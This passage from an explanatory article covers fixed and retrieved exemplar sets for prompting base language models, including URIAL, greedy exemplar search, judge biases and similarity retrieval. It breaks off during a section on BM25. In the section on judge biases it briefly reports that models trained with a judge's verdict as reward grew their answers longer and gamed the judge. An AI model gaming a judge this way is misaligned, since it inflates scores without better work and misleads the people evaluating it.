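# Fixed and retrieved exemplar sets for prompting base language models

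## What are exemplar sets, and why do base models need them?

An exemplar set is a group of example exchanges that a developer puts at the start of a language model's prompt. Each exemplar pairs an instruction with a response, and because the model works by continuing text, it tends to answer the next instruction in the same manner. Developers mostly use exemplar sets with base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no later training as assistants. The chatbots most people know began as base models and then went through post-training, in which developers adjust the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters) using sample conversations and ratings of its answers. An exemplar set gets some of the same behaviour from a base model without changing its weights.

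An exemplar set can be fixed, with the same exemplars used for every query, or retrieved, with exemplars chosen for each query from a large collection. Few studies directly compare the two on open-ended instructions, and most of those date from 2023 and 2024.

### A base model and a bare instruction

If a user types a question into a base model with no other text, the output is often useless. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), the model tends to repeat the question, add questions of its own, give related background, or answer in a form people dislike, such as a rambling or unhelpful one. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the 7-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2 produced repetitive, meaningless text when prompted directly.

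A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, adds one token, and repeats. Its training text came largely from the web, where a question isn't always followed by an answer. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) points to web pages that list a question beside related questions and answer none of them. When a model trained on many such pages continues a question with five more, its prediction is reasonable, because an instruction alone doesn't establish what kind of document it belongs to.

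Lin and colleagues observe that a few words can be enough to get a base model to answer a question fluently, such as when the text after the question already begins "Thank you for asking! The". Those words belong to a reply, so a reply becomes the likely continuation. Exemplars have the same effect, and they also indicate how long the reply should be, what tone it should take, and how the model should handle an awkward request.

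### In-context learning, exemplars and the two kinds of set

In-context learning is when a model adapts its output to examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) explains how it differs from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of text. If $C$ is the examples and $X$ is the text that follows, a prompted model predicts $X$ using $P(X \mid C)$, the probability of $X$ given $C$. Fine-tuning on $C$ changes $P(X)$, the model's general expectation about text. In the paper's example, a model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on that list doesn't particularly expect the next text it sees to start with 64, though it will continue the counting pattern if the text starts with one.

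An exemplar is an instruction paired with a response that a developer puts in the prompt for the model to imitate. Exemplars come from a collection of such pairs called the exemplar pool. Pools are often datasets first assembled for fine-tuning, and they can hold thousands or hundreds of thousands of pairs. A fixed set has the same exemplars in the same order for every query. With a retrieved set, a program searches the pool for each query and picks exemplars, usually the ones whose instructions most resemble the query.

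The table gives a small invented case, with two exemplars in each prompt and the same query at the end of both.

| Place in the prompt | Instruction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, first exemplar | Explain what a mortgage is. | A mortgage is a loan for buying property. The lender can take the property if the borrower stops paying. |
| Fixed set, second exemplar | Suggest a name for a rowing club. | "The Early Oars" would suit a club that trains at dawn. |
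| Retrieved set, first exemplar | Can I wash a wool coat at home? | Usually, in cool water with a mild detergent. Check the label first and dry the coat flat. |
| Retrieved set, second exemplar | How do I get red wine out of a carpet? | Blot the stain with a dry cloth, then dab it with cold water and a little washing-up liquid. |
| End of either prompt | How do I get candle wax off a tablecloth? | (empty: the model continues from here) |

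The fixed exemplars, which are unrelated to wax or cloth, show only that a short, direct reply follows an instruction. The retrieved exemplars show this too, but they also contain advice on cleaning fabric, some of which may apply to the new query and some of which may be wrong for it.

The prompt is one continuous stretch of text, so it needs markers to separate the instructions and responses. Lin and colleagues put each instruction under a heading with the word "Query" and each response under one with the word "Answer". Their prompt ends immediately after the last "Answer" heading, so the model is most likely to continue with an answer. Han's template instead labels each instruction as a question and introduces each response with "Here's an example answer".

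After a base model finishes its answer, the pattern in the prompt makes another query the likely continuation, so the model goes on to write one. *BOSE* (Luan, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for evaluating base models, describes the model dropping the problem it was given and generating a new one. The usual remedy is a stop sequence, a string that makes the surrounding software end generation as soon as the model produces it. Luan and colleagues use "Problem", the label that opens every exemplar in their prompts. Han uses the label that opens the next question, and Askell and colleagues used the one that marks the human speaker's next turn.

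Huang and colleagues divide such prompts into three parts: the format (the markers), the system prompt (a general description of how the assistant should behave) and the examples. A developer can supply the markers alone. This is called zero-shot prompting ("shot" is an older word for an exemplar), and it is the usual baseline for measuring what the exemplars add. Markers alone help. In a first trial, Huang and colleagues wrapped a query in the markup that developers commonly use when fine-tuning chat models, and the same Llama 2 base model that had repeated itself now gave a relevant reply. It still didn't stop on its own, so the researchers cut its output at the marker that closes a turn.

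### From the 2021 assistant prompt to the 2023 methods

Researchers had prompted base models with examples for some time before anyone used the technique for general assistance. In a 2021 paper, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a fixed prompt of 14 invented conversations between a person and an AI assistant, about 4,600 words long. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, before the team had built any of its evaluations, and did not try to optimise it.

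The GitHub user jareddk posted the full text. It opens with a paragraph describing an assistant that is helpful, polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable", followed by 14 conversations separated by rows of dashes. In one, a person asks whether salt matters when cooking spaghetti. In others, the assistant turns bullet points into an essay, writes Python code to flatten nested dictionaries, and talks through a disagreement about a friend's parenting. When asked about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, the assistant warns that its memory is hazy and suggests looking it up. None of the conversations contains a refusal to help with something dangerous.

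A prompt of that size has a running cost. The models could handle 8,192 tokens at once, and the conversations took up a good part of that space on every query. Askell and colleagues therefore also tried "context distillation", in which they trained a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original did with it. The training minimises

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

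where $p_0$ is the original model, $C$ is the fixed prompt, $p_\theta$ is the copy under training and $X$ is ordinary text from a large corpus. The quantity $D_{KL}$ measures how far the copy's predictions are from those of the prompted original. This alters the weights, so the result is no longer a base model in the strict sense.

Two papers in 2023 set up the comparison between fixed and retrieved sets. Han noted that earlier tests of base models with example prompts had covered multiple-choice tasks but neglected open-ended instructions, then retrieved around nine exemplars for each query. Later that year, Lin and colleagues proposed a fixed prompt consisting of a system prompt and three carefully styled exemplars, and compared it with their own retrieved set.

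### Why people still prompt base models

Capable post-trained models are now easy to get, so for most purposes nobody needs to prompt a base model for answers, though three uses remain.

The first is checking a model during pretraining, the long initial phase of learning to predict text. Developers save copies called checkpoints and want to know whether each improves on the last. Post-training every checkpoint would be slow and expensive, and Han suggested exemplar prompts as a substitute, as did Lin and colleagues. Luan and colleagues, at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, built such a test for problems with known answers and ran it on 96 checkpoints of models with one and two billion parameters. They judged the test by Kendall's rank correlation, which equals 1 if scores rise from each checkpoint to the next and is near 0 if the order is random.

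By 2026 the same idea had spread to longer tasks. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) prompt successive checkpoints of Olmo, an open model family, to write step-by-step instructions, then score the results. The prompt includes examples that show how concise each step should be. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) covers agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in sequence, for instance to repair software. The prompt contains the opening steps of another model's attempt at the same task, and the base model continues from there. Every model compared gets the same opening for a given task, and the researchers check that it doesn't give away the solution.

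Developers can also avoid generating text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a test suite that measures how well a checkpoint predicts the text of existing chat conversations, counting only the tokens that are hard to learn. This suite needs no exemplars, but it doesn't show what the model would write by itself.

Researchers also study base models themselves. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) examines short strings, such as "Alright", that open a model's answer to a mathematics problem. In one experiment, the base models receive four fixed worked examples, with and without the string after them. Plenty of this research uses no exemplars, though. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's later conduct. They told their base models that they were AI assistants and had them choose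 between two actions. For *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the researchers rewrote questions about preferences as unfinished sentences ("My favorite animal is the") and measured the probability of the next word. These methods are simpler than an exemplar set when the researcher needs only a choice or a single word, but they aren't enough to get a full answer to an arbitrary request.

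The last use of exemplar sets is to change a model's behaviour without training it. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) tests Lin and colleagues' prompt as a replacement for fine-tuning in small models and in several languages, since good instruction data outside English is often scarce and expensive. Han also argues that one copy of the weights can serve several styles of assistant at once, even within the same batch of requests, because each style is just a different prompt.

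### How researchers score instruction following

Open-ended requests rarely have a single correct answer, so researchers need human or automated raters to judge the responses. Askell and colleagues had contractors compare responses from two models and choose the more helpful and honest one. They converted about 6,000 of these choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. The contractors barely distinguished the 13-billion-parameter model from the 52-billion-parameter one. Askell and colleagues doubted that the two were equally capable and attributed the result to the contractors' limited training and incentive to work quickly.

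Most work since 2023 relies on judge scores, which are ratings or preferences from another language model. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and had ChatGPT rate the safety of answers to a separate group of harmful requests.

MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, hand-curated according to *BLEUBERI* (2025). Each question has two turns, a request and a follow-up, and the usual metric is the judge's average score. The second turn is awkward for a prompted base model because its exemplars may all be single exchanges. Lin and colleagues append the conversation so far as if it were another exemplar. Han left open how to handle multi-turn dialogue with retrieved exemplars.

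AlpacaEval measures a model's win rate on 805 instructions from five earlier datasets. For each instruction, a judge compares the model's answer with that of a fixed reference model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. The rate means little unless the reader knows which reference model was used, because a weak one can make a mediocre model look excellent. Some papers also count draws, which makes the rate higher.

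Judges have known biases, and length is the most important. Lin and colleagues criticise win-rate leaderboards for favouring longer outputs, and suspect a preference for politeness too. Chang and colleagues trained models with a judge's verdict as the reward. Without a length penalty, the answers grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times the length of the reference text and the scores rose sharply, which they treat as gaming of the judge. The second version of AlpacaEval offers a length-controlled win rate to correct for this bias, and *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025) is one of the papers that report it.

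A judge might also favour text from its own model family. Chang and colleagues tested this by having four judges score the same outputs from GPT, Gemini and Claude models. The scores varied by judge but the ranking stayed the same, which is more reassuring for rankings than for comparisons of raw scores between papers. Judges seem fairly accurate overall. In the same study, five judges agreed with the majority of human annotators on 76.5% to 83% of cases, slightly below the 84.7% to 88.5% for individual annotators. However, the judges were answering a narrow yes-or-no question about whether a set of instructions would fail, and style can more easily influence a general judgment of quality.

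Bias toward long, polite answers matters more than usual when comparing exemplar sets, because exemplars directly influence the length and politeness of the answer. A set of long, courteous, neatly numbered responses may well score higher than a set of terse ones, even where the information is no better. Lin and colleagues print the average word count beside each score, so readers can at least compare lengths. Benchmarks with explicit requirements avoid much of this problem. IFEval, for example, reports the proportion of instructions that a model's responses satisfy.

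## How is a fixed set chosen, and how well does it work?

A developer can write the exemplars by hand, draw them at random from a good dataset, or search a pool for the ones that score best. The best-known hand-written set is URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), a system prompt and three exemplars that Lin and colleagues proposed in 2023. Most later work on fixed sets builds on URIAL or proposes an alternative to it.

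### The URIAL prompt

The default version is 1,011 tokens (671 words) long. It opens with a few lines of rules, which Lin and colleagues took from the system prompt of Llama 2's chat version. Under these rules, the assistant should be helpful and honest and give detailed, well-structured answers, and it may refuse some controversial requests.

In one exemplar, a user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The response declines, sympathises, and suggests talking to someone trustworthy or reporting the theft. In another, the user casts the assistant as a detective who must get a confession without violating the suspect's rights. In the last, the user asks for common types of renewable energy. The detective and energy responses both open with a greeting, give a numbered list in which each item names a topic and then explains it, and end with a friendly close.

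Lin and colleagues chose this style after comparing base models with their chat versions. They had a chat model write an answer, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token at that point. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The models disagreed mostly on words that set the tone or structure, such as "Hello", "However" and "Remember", and on words that open a refusal. If post-training mainly changes style, exemplars may only need to demonstrate style.

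To test the prompt, Lin and colleagues built just-eval-instruct, a set of 1,000 instructions, 200 of them harmful. On Llama 2 7B, markers alone averaged 2.90 out of 5, a few plainly written exemplars averaged 3.18, and URIAL averaged 4.33, with the team's retrieval baseline in between. About a third of URIAL's lead over the plain exemplars came from safety, which rose from 1.97 to 4.29. This is unsurprising because one of URIAL's three exemplars is a refusal. Helpfulness also rose, from 3.32 to 4.22.

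The exemplars improve the answers more than the rules and markers do. Huang and colleagues removed parts of the prompt in turn and had GPT-4o score the answers. With Llama 2 70B, the complete prompt averaged 4.83, the exemplars without rules or markers 4.73, and the rules and markers without exemplars 3.81. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher with exemplars than the 70-billion-parameter model did without them. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, also found that the rules made little difference to MT-Bench scores.

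"URIAL" doesn't always mean the same prompt, though. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), where part of the team worked, lists several versions in its code repository and now suggests two with three exemplars each, one safer and one with no refusal. The version Zhao and colleagues print keeps the renewable-energy question but combines it with a word problem about selling clips and a guide to deep-frying a turkey.

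### One, three or eight exemplars

Lin and colleagues varied the number of exemplars and measured the average score on just-eval-instruct. The one-exemplar version keeps only the renewable-energy question. The eight-exemplar version adds one exemplar each for mathematics, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety.

| Exemplars | Prompt length (tokens) | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
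| 1 | 543 | not reported | not reported | 4.62 |
| 3 | 1,011 | 4.33 | 4.63 | 4.74 |
| 8 | 2,026 | 4.37 | 4.62 | not reported |

Going from three to eight examples doubles the length of the prompt and barely changes the average score. On Llama 2 7B, safety rose from 4.29 to 4.97, but every other aspect fell, with helpfulness dropping from 4.22 to 4.08. Lin and colleagues recommend using three examples.

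Lin and colleagues also tried a different set of three exemplars on Mistral 7B, which scored 4.64 against 4.63 for the default, and concluded that URIAL is robust to the choice. One alternative set on one model is weak evidence for that. Huang and colleagues kept URIAL's three instructions but replaced the responses with ones written by GPT-4. URIAL's own responses did better in every configuration with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, but GPT-4's did better in almost every configuration with the 70-billion-parameter one, so the best set may differ between base models.

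### Greedy search

If the choice of exemplars matters, a developer can try many and keep the best. Zhao and colleagues did this with SkillMix, a dataset of 4,000 instruction-response pairs. Its makers had a strong model list the skills that instruction following requires, then had a model write an exchange for each randomly chosen pair of skills. One exchange combines "developing training programs" with "digital proficiency" in a request for help planning computer lessons for older people.

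The search is greedy, meaning that it adds the best single exemplar at each step and never revisits an earlier choice:

1. Draw 100 candidates at random from SkillMix.
2. Build 100 prompts, each with the three URIAL exemplars and one candidate.
3. Have the base model answer MT-Bench under each prompt, have GPT-4-Turbo score the answers, and keep the candidate with the highest first-turn score.
4. Drop the weaker candidates (those with a first-turn score below 6.2), add each remaining one to the winning prompt, score the new prompts several times, and keep the best as the fifth exemplar.
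5. Repeat for the sixth.

With 100 candidates and MT-Bench's 80 questions, the first round of the greedy method requires 8,000 judged first-turn answers, or 16,000 if the judge scores both turns. Testing every possible set would require far more, because there are 161,700 ways to choose three exemplars from 100. Scoring them all on first turns alone would take nearly 13 million judged answers.

Zhao and colleagues then re-scored the winning prompts with GPT-4, the benchmark's usual judge. They also measured the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on the second version of AlpacaEval, which they had not used in the search.

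| Prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2, MT-Bench first turn | Mistral 7B v0.2, AlpacaEval (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench first turn | Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL (3 exemplars) | 7.00 | 8.22 | 6.95 | 7.28 |
| URIAL + 1 found | 7.52 | 7.53 | 7.61 | 8.61 |
| URIAL + 2 found | 7.47 | 7.78 | 7.77 | 8.16 |
| URIAL + 3 found | 7.43 | 8.55 | 7.81 | 8.19 |

Most of the MT-Bench gain comes from the first added exemplar, the fourth in the set. The next two together add 0.20 on Llama 3.1 8B and slightly lower the score on Mistral 7B. The fourth exemplar alone matched the best first-turn score that Zhao and colleagues reached by adding larger numbers of random exemplars. The search may not be the only reason for this result, since most of the 100 candidates improved the score when added as a fourth exemplar.

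### Overfitting to the benchmark

The search chooses exemplars by their scores on the same 80 questions used in the final test, so some of the gain may come from exemplars that happen to suit those questions. Using a different judge for the final test guards against quirks of one judge, but not against overfitting to the questions.

AlpacaEval is the better check, and its results are mixed. On Llama 3.1 8B, every searched prompt beat plain URIAL, but the win rate peaked with one added exemplar while the MT-Bench score kept rising as more were added. On Mistral 7B, the first two searched prompts did worse than URIAL, and the third did better by a third of a percentage point, or about three of the 805 instructions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search doesn't completely overfit to MT-Bench, which seems fair, but the Mistral results give little reason to expect a gain on new instructions.

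Zhao and colleagues also tested whether exemplars transfer between models. They took exemplars found for Mistral 7B in another dataset, Evol-Instruct, and added them to URIAL on two other base models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 8.28 on MT-Bench with URIAL alone, and 8.36, 7.79 and 8.58 with one, two and three added exemplars. A long-context version of Llama 2 7B scored 5.19 with URIAL alone, and 5.56, 5.57 and 5.10 with the additions. Since the added exemplars did not help consistently, a developer who changes the base model should probably run the search again, or at least test the old set.

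### Random exemplars from a curated pool

Searching for the best exemplars may be unnecessary if the pool is good enough. Zhao and colleagues replaced URIAL's exemplars with three drawn at random from SkillMix and averaged the results over five draws. On first-turn MT-Bench scores, the random exemplars matched URIAL on Mistral 7B and beat it on Llama 3.1 8B. Three random exemplars from Evol-Instruct, a set of 70,000 pairs of varying complexity, did worse than URIAL on both models.

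The gap is wider on AlpacaEval. Three random SkillMix exemplars gave win rates of 12.5% on Mistral 7B and 11.6% on Llama 3.1 8B, higher than any prompt in the table above. All the searched prompts also contain the three URIAL exemplars, and keeping them may have lowered win rates here more than the search raised them.

Exemplars from Evol-Instruct worked much better when chosen by search than at random. The greedy search raised Mistral 7B's first-turn score from 6.99 to 7.69 with two added exemplars, more than the search over SkillMix achieved on that model. A large dataset of uneven quality still contains good exemplars, but a random draw is less likely to include them.

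### Mismatched instructions and responses

Some of the score comes from the decoding settings rather than the exemplars. Lin and colleagues' software always picks the most probable next token and penalises tokens that have already appeared, which stops a base model from repeating itself. With these settings and no exemplars, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first turns, against 7.00 with URIAL. With more random sampling, the model did much worse without exemplars, while its score with URIAL held steady in almost every setting. The gap was clearer on AlpacaEval, where the win rate was about 3% without exemplars and about 8% with URIAL.

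Zhao and colleagues then damaged the exemplars to test whether correctness matters for open-ended instructions. Earlier research on classification had found that exemplars with random labels work nearly as well as correctly labeled ones. The table shows first-turn MT-Bench scores for the three URIAL exemplars, and for a set of six that adds the three from the search.

| Exemplars in the prompt | Mistral 7B, 3 | Mistral 7B, 6 | Llama 3.1 8B, 3 | Llama 3.1 8B, 6 |
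|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Instructions without responses | 5.90 | 5.53 | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Responses without instructions | 6.94 | 7.02 | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Each response moved to the next instruction | 5.04 | 5.59 | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Random response from the same category | 6.24 | 4.63 | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| Random response from another category | 4.13 | 1.50 | 3.73 | 4.36 |
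| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 7.43 | 6.95 | 7.81 |

For open-ended instructions, exemplars with wrong answers hurt performance. A random response from the same category, such as the answer to a different coding question, has the right style but the wrong content. With three such exemplars, the model scored about the same as with none, and with six it scored clearly worse. Responses from another category also have the wrong style, and three of them lowered the score by more than two points on both models. Pairing each response with the next instruction also lowers the score, even though the responses themselves are unchanged. This is probably because the prompt sets a pattern of answering a different question, and the model continues it.

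With three exemplars, responses alone do almost as well as correct instruction-response pairs, which fits Lin and colleagues' view that a few exemplars mostly convey style. With six, correct pairs score 0.83 higher on Llama 3.1 8B, so the match between instruction and response seems to matter more as the set grows. Checking that each response answers its instruction takes little effort, and including a mismatched pair can be worse than including none.

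### The gap to post-trained models

Lin and colleagues reported that a base model with URIAL could outscore its post-trained version. On just-eval-instruct, Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL, and its official instruction-tuned version scored 4.44. Llama 2 70B scored 4.74 with URIAL, and its chat version scored 4.67. Only 8% of the benchmark's instructions came from MT-Bench, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison on all of MT-Bench and with more models. The table shows five of their comparisons. The post-trained GPT-4 is the March 2023 release.

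| Model | First turn, URIAL | First turn, post-trained | Second turn, URIAL | Second turn, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL wins the first turn on only two models, both from Lin and colleagues' original tests. It loses the first turn on the others, and its second-turn scores are lower on all of them. The comparison dates from 2024, and none of the models is newer than Llama 3.1. Post-training has advanced since then, so the gap is probably wider now.

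Huang and colleagues found a similar gap on MT-Bench, where Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model averaged 5.71 and the 70-billion-parameter base model averaged 5.68 with its best exemplar prompt. On IFEval, which checks whether responses meet explicit requirements, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter base models met fewer requirements with exemplars than with no added prompt, and the 70-billion-parameter base model did about the same (31.1 against 30.9). Exemplars that all use one layout may make it harder for a model to follow a request for a different one, although Huang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

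Raw scores also differ between papers. For Llama 2 7B with URIAL on MT-Bench, AI2 reports 4.83 and Huang and colleagues report 3.35, perhaps because the prompt versions, judges or generation settings differed.

It is fairer to compare prompting with fine-tuning on the same small number of exemplars, and the fixed set does well in that comparison. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on as few as 3 and as many as 4,000 SkillMix pairs. Up to about 50 pairs, fine-tuning and prompting gave almost the same first-turn score, and past that fine-tuning kept improving. On Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning needed 2,000 pairs or more to match 20 to 30 exemplars in the prompt. Fine-tuning was better on second turns for both models, even though all the SkillMix pairs were single exchanges.

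### Exemplars with a second turn

URIAL contains only single exchanges. On Mistral 7B, it lowered the second-turn score from 5.68 with no exemplars to 5.55, and adding more single exchanges lowered it further.

Zhao and colleagues tried two-turn exemplars, which they made by having GPT-4o read a single exchange, ask a follow-up question and answer it. Extending URIAL's three exemplars in this way raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44 and its first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.31. The best second-turn result, 6.71, came from adding three two-turn SkillMix exemplars to the original three single-turn ones, with a line of text between the two groups. Six two-turn exemplars did worse than three.

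On Mistral 7B, the same mixed prompt raised the second-turn score from 5.55 to 6.31. The post-trained versions score 7.73 for Llama 3.1 8B and 7.21 for Mistral 7B, so the mixed prompt closes more than half of the gap on Llama and a little under half on Mistral.

### Choosing fixed sets since 2025

Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, replaced hand-writing with a procedure. They began with exemplars from UltraChat, a large dialogue collection, and SORRY-Bench, a dataset of requests that a model should refuse. For each candidate $c$ they measured its "value impact", the average change in the judge's score when $c$ is in the prompt:

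$$\overline{\delta_c^v} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\big(v(o_c) - v(o)\big)$$

Here $Q$ is a validation set of 50 queries, $v$ is the judge's score on one aspect such as helpfulness, $o$ is the base model's answer to query $q$ with no exemplar, and $o_c$ is its answer with $c$ in the prompt. Hua and colleagues kept the 20 best candidates from each source, had GPT-4o rewrite the candidates' responses, and searched for the best combination of three. Unlike the greedy search on MT-Bench, their search used validation queries that were not in the final test.

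Rewriting the candidates helped much more than ranking them. When GPT-4o gave the factual candidates a three-part structure, more detail and a conversational tone, their average value impact rose from 0.18 to 1.02. Starting from the 20 top-ranked candidates instead of 20 random ones added only about 0.1 to the finished set's value impact. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' emphasis on style.

The improvement over URIAL was small. On just-eval-instruct, the best-balanced set (two factual exemplars and a refusal) scored 4.16 against URIAL's 4.15 on Llama 2 7B, 4.60 against 4.50 on Mistral 7B, and 3.48 against 3.51 on OLMo 7B. A set of three factual exemplars did better on MT-Bench, with 6.74 against 6.46 on Mistral 7B, but its safety score on Llama 2 7B was 2.81 against URIAL's 4.42. The factual set's AlpacaEval answers were also longer than URIAL's on all three models, by about 80 words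 on Mistral 7B, although Hua and colleagues argue that their sets improve answers without making them longer. Length bias in the judge could therefore explain part of the gain.

*Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) presents a method that uses far fewer exemplars, and reports results as good as or better than those of fine-tuned models. Computer science graduate students compared answers to 100 instructions from each of two benchmarks, and their preferences agreed with the automated scores.

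Other recent work tries to reduce the computation needed for the search. Purohit, V and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning*, treat it as a bandit problem, which is like finding the best slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each possible set of exemplars is a machine, and each pull tests that set on the model. Their method keeps a shortlist of promising sets, tests one set per step, and uses a simple linear model to estimate the scores of the rest. It needed 87% fewer model calls than earlier selection methods, with no loss of performance. The simpler method in *ClusterFewshot* (2026) builds two kinds of candidate set, one from the highest-scoring examples overall and one from the best example in each cluster of similar ones, and keeps the set that does better on validation data. These methods suit tasks with a ready measure of success,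 such as classification accuracy. The reductions in computation may not carry over to open-ended instructions, where a judge has to score every trial.

A more efficient search still produces the same set for every query. V, Levi and Anand (2026), in *Data Efficient Sample Selection for In-Context Learning*, point out that such a set can fail when a new query needs a skill that none of its exemplars demonstrates. They use the bandit search to train a model that ranks sets for each query, and report accuracy 8% to 16% higher than strong bandit methods with linear scoring.

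## How does similarity retrieval build a prompt for each query?

For each query, similarity retrieval builds a prompt from the exemplars in the pool whose instructions most resemble the query. For example, a question about a stain brings up exemplars on cleaning, and a request for a poem brings up other poems.

### Origin in work on GPT-3

The method goes back to GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Early users drew exemplars at random from a task's training data. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) showed that accuracy varied with the draw, ranging from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random draws when the task was to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive.

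One experiment tested whether closeness to the query affects accuracy, using 100 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. For each question, the prompt contained either the 10 nearest questions in the training data or the 10 farthest. GPT-3 scored 46% with the nearest and 31% with the farthest.

The KATE method retrieves the training examples nearest to each test input and uses them as exemplars. It finds them with an encoder, a smaller language model that converts text into an embedding. The table compares KATE with the same number of random exemplars, and with a program that returns the nearest neighbours' own answers without using GPT-3.

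| Task (exemplars per prompt) | Random exemplars | Neighbours' answers, no GPT-3 | KATE, general encoder | KATE, best encoder tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film review sentiment (3) | 88.0 | 50.2 | 92.0 | 93.4 |
| ToTTo, describing a table in words (2) | 28.4 | 14.1 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| Natural Questions (64) | 28.6 | 24.0 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Web Questions (64) | 41.0 | 23.9 | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA (10) | 59.2 | 26.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 |

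The ToTTo scores measure overlap with a reference text, and the others are percentages of correct answers. Retrieval helped on every task when the encoder was suitable, but on TriviaQA the general encoder did worse than randomly chosen exemplars. The neighbours' answers alone scored far lower, so GPT-3 was usually doing more than repeating them. But on IMDB, a vote among the neighbours reached 92.5% with an encoder already fine-tuned on sentiment data, and adding GPT-3 raised that by only about one point.

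Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the pool from 1,000 to 70,000 questions. Accuracy with retrieved exemplars rose as the pool grew, while accuracy with random ones hardly changed. All of these tasks have short answers and many solved examples of the same kind. Han applied the method to open-ended instructions two years later.

### The procedure

A developer does the first three steps once, and a program does the rest for every query.

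1. Clean the pool. Remove broken or duplicate pairs, and pairs that make sense only as part of a longer conversation.
2. Embed each instruction. The encoder usually reads only the instruction, because the query has no response yet to compare with.
3. Store the embeddings in an index, a data structure for finding nearby vectors quickly.
4. Embed the query with the same encoder.
5. Rank the pool by similarity to the query.
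6. Going down the ranking, skip any exemplar that is too long.
7. Add exemplars until the prompt has reached a set number of them, or until the next one would exceed a token budget.
8. Put the chosen exemplars in order.
9. Add the query at the end, with the marker that opens a response.

The usual measure in step 5 is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. For a query vector $u$ and a pool vector $v$,

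$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

The dot product $u \cdot v$ multiplies matching components and adds the results, and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose the query is "How do I get candle wax off a tablecloth?", its embedding is (2, 1, 2), and the prompt has room for two exemplars. The embedding's length is $\sqrt{4+1+4} = 3$. Real embeddings have hundreds of components, and no single component has an obvious meaning.

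| Instruction in the pool | Embedding | Length | Dot product | Cosine | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I get red wine out of a carpet? | (4, 0, 3) | 5 | 14 | 0.93 | 2.45 |
| Can I wash a wool coat at home? | (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 8 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| Write a poem about a candle. | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | 11 | 0.73 | 3.46 |
| Explain what a mortgage is. | (1, 2, −2) | 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 4.24 |

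For the carpet question, the dot product is 2×4 + 1×0 + 2×3 = 14, and the cosine is 14 ÷ (3×5) = 0.93. The carpet and the coat fill the two places. If the carpet answer were over the length limit, the program would skip that example and take the coat and the poem.

Other measures can give different results. The raw dot product favours long vectors, so here it would select the poem instead of the coat. Straight-line distance selects the same two exemplars as cosine but ranks the coat first. Scaling every vector to length 1 removes these disagreements, since the dot product then equals the cosine and the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos(u,v)$. Liu and colleagues used straight-line distance with their general encoder and cosine with the fine-tuned ones.

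Ranking this way is fast, but *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that it does not account for the language model's existing knowledge, so an exemplar can be very close to the query and still add nothing new.

### Ranking by shared words

BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, needs no encoder. It scores a pool entry $d$ by the words $w$ that it shares with the query $q$:

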